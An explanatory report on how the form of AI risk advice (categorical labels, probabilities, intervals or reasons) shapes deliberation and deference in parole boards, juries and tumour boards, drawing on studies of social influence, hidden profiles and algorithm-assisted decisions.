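# Labels, probabilities and reasons: how the form of AI advice changes group deliberation

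## What an AI advisor can tell a group, and how groups decide

Parole boards, courts and hospitals use software that estimates how likely an event is, such as a new offense, a missed hearing or a relapse. Often a few people must then discuss the case and settle on one decision. In this report, a *panel* is any such group, whether a jury, a board or a medical team. An *AI advisor* is a system that gives an estimate or recommendation to the people who make the final decision. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, likewise distinguish advisory AI, which supplies input and leaves the decision to a person, from systems that act alone or act until somebody overrides them.

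The designers of an AI advisor have to choose how it expresses its estimate. That choice may change what group members learn from the advice, how they combine it with their own evidence, and how long they argue. Finding out whether it does requires combining research on how people interpret statements of risk with research on how groups reach decisions, two literatures that developed mostly separately.

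### One estimate in five forms

For example, a parole panel made up of a chair, a psychologist and a community member might have to decide whether to release a 24-year-old man who has served three years for burglary. An AI advisor has compared his record with past cases and estimates a 62% chance that he will commit a new offense within two years. The panel could receive that estimate in any of these forms.

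| Form | What the panel reads | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical label | "High risk" | One of a few named classes. Designers usually make them by cutting a score at fixed points, the cut-offs |
| Probability word | "He is likely to reoffend" | A verbal expression of chance |
| Numerical probability | "62%" or "62 in 100" | A chance stated as a number |
| Interval | "62%, with a 90% interval from 54% to 70%" | A range, given with or instead of a single number, with a stated chance of containing the true value |
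| Reasons | "Three earlier burglaries, under 25, no job offer; has completed drug treatment" | The considerations the advisor offers for its estimate |

The number is meaningful only with a specified event, period and comparison group. Here it means that about 62 of 100 people with records like this man's would offend again within two years. The "true value" in the interval from 54% to 70% is the rate among people like him. It can't be a value for the man himself, because he will either reoffend or not, so his value is 100% or 0%, and both are outside the interval.

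None of the five forms is a recommendation to refuse release. Baines and colleagues define advice as communication with actual or apparent intent to guide the decision-maker's action, and a bare 62% meets that definition only because it is given to people who are about to act. A panel could accept the figure and still release the prisoner if it judged that the likely offenses were minor or that another year in prison would be worse.

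### Two meanings of "confidence"

"How confident is the system?" can mean how likely the event is or how certain the advisor's estimate is. Two estimates can give the same probability but differ in certainty. Suppose the 62% chance of reoffending is based on 100 comparable past cases, of which 62 ended in a new offense. Ordinary sampling error then gives a 90% interval of roughly 54% to 70%. With 10,000 comparable cases and 6,200 new offenses, the estimate is still 62%, but the interval shrinks to about 61% to 63%.

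Many systems print a predicted class with a "confidence", so a man with a 10% chance of reoffending appears as "will not reoffend, confidence 90%". The 90% is just the chance that he will not reoffend. It doesn't reflect how many cases the estimate is based on, though a panel member could easily think it does.

### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

If the man is released and does not reoffend, that one case cannot show whether the 62% forecast was wrong. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, uses an election to make the same point. Nobody can mark a single forecast that Donald Trump has a 30% chance of winning as correct or incorrect. People can check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and results over many cases. Suppose the advisor gave 50 of 100 released prisoners a 62% chance of reoffending, and 31 of them did. It gave the other 50 an 18% chance, and nine of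 them did. Both groups match their forecasts exactly, so the advisor is calibrated.

Calibration alone does not make advice useful. Forty of the 100 applicants reoffended, so an advisor that answered "40%" every time would also be calibrated, but it would not help a panel tell one applicant from another. Real boards have the added difficulty that they never learn whether the people they kept in prison would have reoffended.

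Measuring how a panel uses advice requires a prediction that can be right or wrong in each case. Suppose the advisor turns any probability above 50% into "will reoffend" and any below into "will not". It is then right about 72 of the same 100 people (31 + 41) and wrong about 28 (19 + 9). *Over-reliance* is the share of the 28 wrong predictions that the panel follows. *Under-reliance* is the share of the 72 right predictions that it rejects. The two invented panels below each make their own prediction after seeing the AI's.

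| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right | 63 of 72 | 70 of 72 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong | 21 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 3% |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Agrees with the AI, all cases | 84 | 84 |
| Panel's own prediction is right | 70 | 84 |

Both panels agree with the AI in 84 cases out of 100, but one does slightly worse than the AI would have alone, and the other does much better.

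### Why members come to agree

The three members of a panel read the same estimate, but they also influence one another. The standard account of how they do so comes from *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955). *Informational influence* is influence to accept what another person provides as evidence about reality. *Normative influence* is influence to conform to another person's positive expectations, meaning those that earn approval when met. If the psychologist moves toward refusal because the chair has seen many burglars come back, the influence is informational. If the community member then agrees because she does not want to hold everybody up, it is normative. Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two usually occur together and that people can voice agreement with something they do not believe.

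In their experiment, 101 students judged which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The task was easy, but on most rounds the other participants gave the same wrong answer. Some students sat behind partitions and saw the others' supposed choices as lights on a panel. When the experimenters told these students that they formed a group, and that the most accurate groups would win theater tickets, each made an average of 12.5 socially influenced errors, compared with 5.9 without that instruction. The prize was for accuracy, so going along with a wrong answer could only hurt the group's chances. Even so, seven of the 15 students in the group condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the others.

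Students made far fewer errors when they wrote down their own judgment first. In the face-to-face version, errors fell from 7.1 to 1.7 among students who wrote their answer on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect. Writing on an erasable pad that only the student would see helped less. These results come from individuals facing scripted or simulated companions, and nobody in the experiment argued for an answer.

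### The pull of an early majority

Although jurors argue, their first vote predicts the verdict well. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, 136 with mock juries and 70 with data from real ones. In the best-known result, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago interviewed jurors from 225 real trials and found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time.

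An initial majority pulls a jury more strongly toward acquittal than toward conviction. Pooling results from six-person juries, most of them mock, Devine and colleagues found that an initial four-to-two majority for acquittal ended in acquittal 79% of the time. A four-to-two majority for conviction ended in conviction only 45% of the time, and 35% of those juries reached no verdict. Mock juries therefore lean toward acquittal more than the initial vote split alone would suggest, although the few field studies suggest that this leniency is weaker in real juries. The jury figures don't show whether a parole panel leans toward caution in the same way, or whether caution there means refusing release.

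A majority may win largely because more people are there to supply its arguments, rather than because of pressure. In one experiment in the review, Garold Stasser and colleagues assembled mock juries with a two-thirds majority and had two members of that majority argue for the opposite verdict. Jurors' changes of mind depended more on the number of arguments on each side than on the initial head count. But when juries in a study by Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod decided three charges in turn, the content of discussion added most to the prediction of the first verdict, which suggests that the size of the factions became the main influence on later votes. Arguments and pressure probably both matter, in proportions that depend on how long the panel has been sitting and what it has already settled.

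### Facts that only one member holds

A majority that wins by having more arguments is harmless if the arguments reflect the evidence, but often they don't, because members know different things. Suppose the three members of the parole panel have eleven equally weighty facts between them, seven for release and four against. All three have read the criminal record, which contains the four facts against release and one of the facts for it. Each member also knows two favorable facts that the others don't. For example, only the chair has seen the employer's letter, and only the psychologist knows how treatment went. Each member therefore knows three facts for release and four against, and leans toward refusal, even though the panel's combined facts favor release.

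This is a *hidden profile*, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that only one of them knows. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes this distribution with abstract items and explains why discussion tends not to lead the group to the best option. A fact that three people know has three chances of being mentioned, and people also tend to bring up what supports the view they already hold.

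Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. If each member has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 88%, and a fact known to only one comes up half the time. On average the panel hears 3.5 facts against release and 3.9 in favor, so the seven-to-four lead for release nearly disappears. If members instead mention facts that fit their leaning with probability 0.6 and facts that cut against it with probability 0.3, the panel hears an average of 3.7 facts against release and 2.5 in favor. The discussion has then confirmed the mistake, although nobody lied or hid anything. An AI estimate given to all three members is also shared information, and if it rests on the criminal record, it adds weight to the case against release, which all three could already see.

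Stasser and Titus tested their account on four-person groups of students, who chose among three candidates for student body president. Groups picked the best candidate 83% of the time when every member read the full profiles, but 18% of the time when the experimenters divided the information so that the best candidate looked weak to each member. Of 25 groups that began split three to one, 24 chose the majority's candidate.

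The effect has held up. According to *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on group decisions in pediatric cardiology, face-to-face clinical teams were significantly more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis in cases that contained a hidden profile. But groups don't always fail. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) gave 44 real groups of three to six people a faculty hiring task of this kind and told them to value every attribute equally, and 23 groups chose correctly. Such tasks also have a right answer by design. Stasser and Titus used "best" only for the option that the group's combined information favors. A parole decision, in which members may weigh the same fact differently, has no predetermined right answer.

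### What deliberation looks like from outside

Three people can spend an hour in a room without deliberating, so a usable definition of *deliberation* needs signs that an observer could count. There are three such signs: members raise facts, they exchange reasons, and an initial disagreement lasts long enough for them to examine it.

Facts are the easiest to count. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that three-person groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, but that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of the decision. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, which found a correlation of 0.56 between the pooling of unique facts and decision quality. For the parole panel, the useful measure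 would be how many of the six scattered facts anyone mentioned.

A group can mention a fact without using it. Nicholson and colleagues also cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail a hidden profile even if every fact came out, because members keep judging new facts by the preference they started with. Reasons therefore matter separately from facts. A member gives a reason by linking a fact to a conclusion ("he finished treatment, so the old burglaries are weaker evidence"), and somebody answers. The order of discussion matters too. In one face-to-face experiment they describe, 40% of groups solved the problem when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first.

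In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied disagreement by sorting students into three-person groups according to the job candidate each privately preferred. Among groups whose members all favored the same wrong candidate, 7% chose the right one. This rose to 26% when members disagreed but were all wrong, and to 62% when they disagreed and one member favored the right candidate. Video recordings showed that groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available facts and talked for 26 minutes, while unanimous groups mentioned 54% and talked for 15 minutes. Members of one unanimous group mentioned no facts and stopped once they found that their preferences matched.

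The length of a discussion is a poor sign of whether a group will succeed. In the study by Sharika and colleagues, successful and unsuccessful groups talked for about the same time. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, name the intensity and bias of the discussion as the two things a group has to get right, and a long discussion can still be biased.

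### Why agreement with the AI proves little

*Deference* means adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, without weighing it against the panel's own evidence. If the parole panel reads "high risk" and refuses release, the vote alone doesn't show whether the panel deferred. The members may have leaned towards refusal before they saw the label. They may have treated the label as one piece of evidence, checked it against the employer's letter and the treatment record, and found that they supported it. Or two members may have reached refusal on their own while the third gave in to them, which is conformity to people and has little to do with the AI.

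A group and an AI will sometimes agree even if the AI has no influence. If an unaided panel predicts correctly in 70% of cases and the AI in 72%, and their errors are unrelated, they will give the same answer in about 59 cases out of 100 (0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.28). Since both read much of the same record, their errors will tend to coincide and the real figure will be higher. To separate deference from other sources of agreement, a researcher needs each member's private judgment from before the advice arrived, enough cases in which the AI is wrong, and a record of the facts and reasons raised in discussion. Testing the suggestion that groups follow AI more than individuals do requires the same evidence.

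## Deference: what groups do when an AI gives them a verdict

Following an AI advisor is often right. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 90% of bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations performed worse than the algorithm.

Whether a panel justifiably relies on an AI or defers to it depends on what the panel does with evidence the AI didn't have. Suppose the parole panel receives a bare "will reoffend", with no probability or reasons. In the earlier example, 31 of the 50 prisoners who received this prediction reoffended, so the verdict amounts to a 62% chance, or odds of 31 to 19. With no other evidence, the panel would be justified in following it. But the panel also has the employer's letter and the treatment record, which the AI never saw. If papers as good as these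 are three times as common among prisoners who stay out of trouble as among those who reoffend, and tell the panel something that the criminal record doesn't, the odds fall to about 10 to 19, a 35% chance. A panel that treats the verdict as evidence will then predict that the man won't reoffend. If it reads the papers and still repeats the AI's prediction because it came from the AI, it has deferred.

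There is a plausible argument that a bare verdict makes deference more likely. All the members begin with the same answer in front of them, so fewer of them come to the discussion with a different one. A member who departs from the verdict has to defend doing so to colleagues, and perhaps later to the public, while nobody has to defend going along. If the members disagree, the verdict lets them stop arguing without anyone giving in to a colleague. The lack of detail matters because members can't tell how much evidence of their own it would take to outweigh the verdict. "Will reoffend" could stand for a probability of 51% or 95%, and could rest on facts that the panel has already counted or on facts it lacks.

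Each step could fail, though. A shared starting point can also provoke an argument, and a tired panel could defer to a probability like "62%" as easily as to a label like "will reoffend".

### The same verdicts for groups and individuals

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared groups and individuals who saw the same bare verdicts. They recruited 326 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile listed eight features, such as age, race, earlier crimes and the current charge. The AI advice came from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that courts in several states have used. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to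 10, but participants saw only "will reoffend" (for scores of 5 and above) or "will not reoffend".

All participants first practiced alone on eight cases and learned after each one whether they and COMPAS had been right. COMPAS was right in five of the eight, about as often as the participants. They then judged six cases without feedback. Ninety-three people worked alone, while 92 groups discussed each case in a chat room until every member had chosen the same prediction. Participants earned a base payment of a dollar plus 40 cents for each correct final prediction.

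| | Individuals | Groups | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% | Yes |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% | Yes |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% | Yes |
| Final prediction correct | 55.3% | 57.8% | No |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, by 13 percentage points when it was right and by 15 when it was wrong. They were therefore no better at telling its good predictions from its bad ones. Accuracy barely changed because COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the profiles in the pool, so the groups' extra reliance added about 7.4 points of accuracy (0.567 × 13) and removed about 6.5 (0.433 × 15). The same two shifts would raise accuracy by about seven points if an AI were right 80% of the time, and lower it by about four if it were right 40% of the time.

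Other results make the groups look less passive. When groups correctly rejected a wrong prediction, their members' average confidence was 4.09 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same. COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for Black defendants in the pool than for White ones. Individuals' predictions were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that groups relied on the AI selectively. But if groups were more selective than individuals, there should be a larger difference between how often they followed right and wrong predictions. That difference was eight points for groups and ten for individuals.

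The comparison has several weaknesses. Forty-three of the 92 groups had shrunk from three members to two, because people dropped out or the researchers removed them for inactivity. Another 22 people assigned to groups that never formed did the task individually, so who worked alone was not entirely random. The study also had no groups working without the AI, so it is unknown how often they would have agreed with COMPAS. A pilot study measured this only for individuals, who agreed with COMPAS on 42.3% of the profiles when they had no advice, well below the 60% among individuals who saw its predictions.

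The experiment's most important limit for the argument about bare verdicts is that everyone saw the same form of advice, either "will reoffend" or "will not reoffend". Groups followed these verdicts more than individuals did, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the labels caused this, or whether groups would have followed a probability or a list of reasons any less. It is also uncertain whether groups generally rely on AI more than individuals do, since a small Italian study found less automation bias (uncritical trust in automated advice) in groups.

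### Where the discussion starts

The chat logs offer some support for the idea that a verdict gives members a common starting point. Many groups began with the AI's verdict. In one, the first message was "I agree with the machine prediction", and in others a member opened with a short summary of the case that included the AI's answer. Some groups then spent the whole discussion on whether COMPAS was right. Some never mentioned the AI, and others reasoned from the profile and cited it only to support a point, as when one participant noted a woman's 42 years without an offense and added that the machine agreed.

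The chat room encouraged groups to start from the AI's verdict, because every chat opened with an automatic message stating the AI's prediction. Starting from a verdict doesn't necessarily mean deferring to it. One participant wrote "I disagree with model" and cited the defendant's many past incidents and the seriousness of the charge, which is the kind of reasoning that deliberation requires. The starting point alone also can't explain why groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, since individuals saw the prediction at the same point. Discussion would have to strengthen the prediction's influence. Chiang and colleagues point out that discussion could also weaken that influence by exposing members to people who disagree.

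Research on individuals gives this part of the argument stronger support. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two studies in which people followed algorithmic advice more closely if they saw it before making a provisional judgment. It also describes work by Andreas Fügener and colleagues, who found that AI advice can make people's answers so similar that combining them works less well. The researchers simulated a group by pooling separate answers, without any discussion between participants.

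A real panel could suffer a similar loss before its discussion began, because an AI verdict could make its members more likely to agree from the start. If each of three members, without advice, is equally likely to favor release or refusal, all three will agree at the outset in 25% of cases. If an AI verdict raises each member's chance of favoring refusal to 80%, they will all agree in 52% of cases. Since groups that agree from the start discuss less, the panel would more often skip the discussion that might have exposed a mistake.

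If AI advice harms deliberation by giving members a common starting point, a panel should find it easier to resist advice that arrives after it has made up its mind. Tumor boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment, provide evidence from real panels. In the late 2010s some boards tried Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted treatments into three classes. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, "Recommended" meant strong evidence in favor, "For consideration" meant a suitable alternative that oncologists might choose on their own judgment, and "Not recommended" meant contraindications or strong evidence against.

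Most of this research measured agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with 2,463 patients to measure how often Watson and the boards recommended consistent treatments. More recent studies also measure agreement. In one from 2026, described in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, a board in Hyderabad, India, and ChatGPT assessed 106 cases in parallel. A board that hasn't seen the AI's answer can't defer to it, so such studies can't show deference.

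*A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a 2019 conference summary by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, did look at whether a group changed its mind. A board in Bangalore first settled on a treatment for each case, then saw Watson's recommendations with the supporting evidence. The board changed its decision in 136 of the 1,000 cases. It attributed 55% of the changes to recent evidence for newer treatments, 30% to a better personalized alternative and the rest to new insights from patient data and clinical experience.

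The board gave those reasons after it had changed its mind, so it may still have been deferring to Watson. The researchers, one of whom had retired from IBM's research division, had no comparison board that reconsidered its decisions without Watson, and they did not test whether the new treatments were better. Watson also presented evidence along with its class, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of bare verdicts. It is at least consistent with a panel keeping most of the decisions it makes before it receives advice.

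### What it costs to overrule the AI

McLaughlin and Spiess of Stanford University built a mathematical model of the claim that people who depart from a verdict have to defend doing so. In it, a single decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one. In a parole case, refusing release is the safe action and granting it is the risky one.

Let *a* be the harm of refusing to release a man who would not have reoffended, *b* the harm of releasing a man who does reoffend, and *p* the chance that the man will reoffend, given everything the decision-maker knows. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *a* for refusal and *p* × *b* for release. Release is the better choice when *p* is below *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

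Now the AI recommends refusal. If the decision-maker releases the man anyway and he reoffends, the decision-maker suffers an additional personal loss *d*, such as an inquiry, a bad headline or private regret. The threshold drops to *a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*). If *a*, *b* and *d* are equal, the decision-maker will release only men whose chance of reoffending is 33% or less. If the AI instead recommends release, the decision-maker suffers the extra loss after a mistaken refusal, and the threshold becomes (*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *d*), which is 67% for the same values. The man, whose chance of reoffending is 40%, would therefore stay in prison if the AI recommended refusal and go free if it recommended release.

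In the model, a recommendation can change the decision-maker's estimate of *p*, as any good evidence does, or it can move the threshold, which makes decisions worse by the standards of anyone who cares only about the outcome. In the example at the start of this section, the panel combined the verdict with its own evidence and arrived at 35%. With a threshold of 50% it would release the man, but if the AI had recommended refusal and the threshold had dropped to 33%, it would refuse. Such a panel has not deferred in the strict sense, since it weighed everything correctly, but its vote looks exactly like deference.

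Institutions could create the extra penalty. Doctors who harm a patient after departing from accepted practice are more vulnerable to malpractice suits, and hiring managers can explain a bad appointment more easily if the candidate did well on every test. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this pressure to be uneven. A judge who jails a harmless defendant rarely faces criticism, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, could also create the extra penalty. If people treat the recommended action as their reference point and feel losses twice as strongly as gains, the model gives thresholds of 33% and 67% when *a* and *b* are equal.

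As the extra penalty grows, people follow the advice more, and in the extreme they overrule it only when they are almost certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can then do more harm than giving none. They suggest that designers issue the more intimidating recommendation less often and let the AI answer "don't know" in borderline cases. If the decision-maker already sees a risk score, then in their model, adding an explicit recommendation only distorts the decision. But a score alone can create the same penalty if a doctor reads a high score as an instruction to order a test. A panel shown "62%" instead of "will reoffend" might therefore still have to defend a decision that departs from it.

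Field evidence that people worry about blame for going against an algorithm comes from judges who decide alone. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and Albright thinks this was because they reduced judges' liability for mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterward. Misconduct before trial changed little. This is consistent with judges fearing they would have to defend a release, but judges who wanted to look tough before an election might have detained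 more people even without an algorithm.

Even so, the judges in the NBER summary overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. If fear of a mistaken release governed their decisions, we would expect them to override recommendations to detain less often than recommendations to release. Perhaps these judges thought detention was a more serious harm than the algorithm's designers did, and would have released even more people without the recommendations.

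It is an open question whether the burden is greater or smaller for a panel. Members can share the blame for a bad outcome, but a dissenter also has to answer to the rest of the panel. The groups in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues faced no inquiry or lawsuit, so their greater reliance on COMPAS can't have come from institutional penalties. When participants later assigned responsibility for each decision, group members gave the AI more credit for correct decisions than individuals did, and gave themselves less. Group members and individuals assigned blame for wrong decisions in much the same way, so groups showed no special tendency to use the AI as a scapegoat.

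### When members can't agree

The clearest examples of deference in the chat logs come from divided groups. One group discussed a man charged with stealing a car. One member thought he might reoffend but wasn't sure, another thought he wouldn't, and a third seemed to agree with each in turn. The third then wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member went along. Nobody had examined the AI's prediction or given a reason to trust it in this case.

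A member with a firm view could prevent this. In another group, one member began by saying that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. A second member objected that this was only the defendant's second offense and that the first was a juvenile one, and the others agreed. Chiang and colleagues suspect, based on a few conversations, that groups accept the AI's answer when all their members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and confidently reject it when one member has a strong opinion against it.

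Tie-breaking could explain most of the difference between individuals, who followed wrong AI predictions 53% of the time, and groups, which followed them 68% of the time. If each group member leaned toward a wrong prediction 53% of the time, independently of the others, three-person groups deciding by majority would follow it 54% of the time. Pairs that went with the AI whenever they split would follow it 78% of the time, because both members would have to reject it to defeat it. With 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, the average would be 65%. The same calculation gives 77% for right predictions, which the groups actually followed 76% of the time.

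On this account, group members trusted the AI no more than individuals did, and the increase in reliance came mainly from pairs that used it to settle disagreements. The good fit doesn't prove that this happened, because members' opinions were probably not independent and other processes could produce the same totals. A simple test would be to analyze the pairs separately from the groups of three.

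An exploratory result from the same study gives some reason to doubt that disagreement generally makes groups defer to the AI. Chiang and colleagues used participants' earlier solo predictions to identify groups whose members responded in opposite ways to a defendant's race or the seriousness of the charge. These diverse groups presumably disagreed more, and so had more ties to break, yet they agreed with the AI in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other groups. There were only 13 diverse groups, so the result is fragile. Disagreement may lead to deference mainly when nobody in the group cares much about the answer.

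An AI can also affect a disagreement by taking a side. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) had ten committees rank three student essays. Each committee had two English teachers in China and an AI member called AESER, which had a full vote. A neural network produced AESER's scores, and a hidden operator decided when it spoke, within fixed rules. Everyone ranked the essays privately, presented their rankings, discussed them for up to 15 minutes and then voted separately.

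Nine of the ten committees ended with the ranking that AESER first proposed. In the tenth, the two teachers persuaded AESER to change its ranking. The result is weaker evidence of deference than it seems, because in seven committees one teacher had agreed with AESER from the start. That teacher and AESER together held a majority of the votes, so the outcome was settled unless the teacher changed their mind.

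In five of those seven committees, the other teacher switched to the majority's ranking, and in the remaining two, the teacher moved closer to it. One of these two still disagreed after hearing her colleague's arguments, but when she noticed that the AI's ranking was identical to her colleague's, she said, "I doubted myself". Another teacher said that a machine with a lot of data behind it made her doubt her own results, especially when a colleague agreed with it. Half the participants said that AESER was more credible because it had been trained on about a thousand essays. Teachers also turned to it to settle disputes. One asked it, "what do you think of both of our views?", but it had no prepared answer to that question.

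The self-doubt may have been justified. If two assessors have independently reached the same ranking, a third has good reason to reconsider her own, and the task had no correct answer that could show whether switching was a mistake. Dissenters often credited their colleague, not the AI, with the arguments that changed their minds. But every committee used AESER, so it is impossible to know how many would have given in to the colleague alone. Along with its scores, AESER provided supporting quotations from the essays and indicated when the scores were uncertain, so if the teachers did defer to it, reasons and stated uncertainty weren't enough to prevent that.

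In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of human and AI opinions more precisely, although without real groups. Sixty laypeople each played an assistant physician who had to choose between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. They saw one symptom and up to three diagnoses, each labelled as coming from a human or an AI clinician. The researchers told them that every symptom and every clinician pointed to the right disease 66.7% of the time, so each piece of evidence deserved equal weight.

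On a scale where 1 is the weight that probability theory prescribes, participants gave their own symptom 1.41, a human diagnosis 1.00 and an AI diagnosis 0.87. Zhong and colleagues interpret the gap between human and AI advice as normative influence. This interpretation is debatable, because no other people were present to approve, and participants may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the instructions claimed.

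The weights allow a rough comparison with the outnumbered teachers. If a participant's symptom suggests appendicitis but one human and one AI clinician both diagnose diverticulitis, the evidence makes diverticulitis 67% likely. A person with the average weights would put it at about 58%, so she would side with the two clinicians, but less firmly than she should. If only the AI disagreed with her, the evidence would be evenly balanced, but she would favor her own diagnosis at about 59%. Participants thus gave AI advice too little weight instead of deferring to it. They decided alone at a screen, however, whereas the teachers had a colleague in the meeting who could argue back.

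In a second experiment, 50 people saw the accuracy of each source, which now varied. They gave human and AI advice the same weight. They sided with three advisors against one in 75% of cases when the three were individually more accurate, but in only about 32% when the three were individually less accurate. A panel told only "will reoffend" has no accuracy figure to consider. Even with these figures, participants were not good at combining evidence, and when it made one disease 99% likely, they chose that disease only 68% of the time.

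## Categorical labels: what a cut-off hides and what it decides

A panel told that a prisoner is "high risk" learns only which side of a cut-off the case falls on, though the advisor could have told it more. The panel also adopts, perhaps without noticing, someone else's judgment about whether a mistaken release is worse than a mistaken refusal.

### When to argue with "high"

Suppose the advisor prints "high" for every prisoner whose estimated chance of reoffending is 0.50 or more. The psychologist on the parole panel has read a prisoner's treatment record, which the advisor was not given. Records this good are a third as common among men who reoffend as among men who don't, which gives a *likelihood ratio* of 1/3. To combine this evidence with the advisor's estimate, she converts the estimate to odds, multiplies by 1/3 and converts the result back to a probability. The calculation assumes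 that among men with the same outcome, good records are as common at high estimates as at low ones.

| What she sees | Odds before the record | Odds after the record | Chance of reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| "52%" | 1.08 | 0.36 | 27% |
| "95%" | 19 | 6.33 | 86% |
| "High", where such men average 75% | 3 | 1 | 50% |

If she thinks the two possible mistakes are equally bad, she should argue for release at 52% and for refusal at 95%. With only the label, she ends up at exactly even odds and can't tell whether to dissent. She might not even be able to work out those odds, since a bare label doesn't come with the 75%.

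Hiding the percentages behind a label can cause a panel to make more mistakes. Suppose the advisor labels 1,000 men "high", of whom half have a 55% chance of reoffending and half a 95% chance. Suppose also that 20% of the men who will reoffend have a good treatment record, compared with 60% of those who won't. Then 300 of the 1,000 have good records, and 150 of those 300 will reoffend. A panel that sees only the label can't tell these 300 apart by risk, so it will be wrong about 150 of them whether it releases them all or refuses them all. A panel that sees the percentages can release the 190 who have a 55% chance and refuse the 110 who have a 95% chance. It will then be wrong about 70 men, 55 who reoffend after release and 15 who are refused but would not have reoffended.

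A label could also keep group members from sharing evidence. Suppose the chair has a letter from an employer that is as strong as the treatment record and independent of it. If both members know only that "high" averages 75%, each privately estimates 50% and has no particular reason to challenge the advice, but their combined evidence lowers the chance to 25%. If the advice had been "52%", each would have been at 27% before anyone spoke, with a clear reason to speak up. This is arithmetic, not an experimental result, but it shows one way a label could make the hidden-profile problem worse.

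### The price of a mistake

Designers can derive a cut-off from the costs of the two errors, just as McLaughlin and Spiess derive the threshold for release. Let *C*<sub>false</sub> be the cost of a false alarm, in which the panel keeps a man in prison who would not have reoffended, and *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of a miss, in which it releases a man who does. Without any penalty for overruling the AI, the cut-off is

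*p*\* = *C*<sub>false</sub> / (*C*<sub>false</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>).

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. In the earlier model, decision-makers set the cut-off using their own view of how bad each error is, but a designer who prints "high" or "low" has already made that judgement for them.

For the man with the 62% estimate, the panel's own papers brought the chance of reoffending down to about 35%. A panel that considers the two errors equally bad should release him, and one that considers a miss three times as bad should refuse. Two members could agree on every fact in the file and still disagree about how to weigh the errors. Parole boards arguably exist to answer questions like how many harmless men to hold to prevent one new burglary.

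Any cut-off implies a judgement about how serious false positives are relative to false negatives. Berk, in *Balancing the costs of forecasting errors in parole decisions*, points out that developers of parole forecasts have almost always treated the two errors symmetrically, which assumes they are equally serious. If they aren't, he argues, the forecasts can be badly misleading.

Even a designer who shares the panel's values can't choose a cut-off that works for every case, because the formula applies to the chance of reoffending after all the evidence is considered, including the panel's own. If a panel wants to refuse release when that chance is above 25%, a 25% cut-off on the AI's estimate is right only when the panel has no further evidence. The cut-off should be 50% if the panel has favorable evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and 10% if it has unfavorable evidence with a ratio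 of 3.

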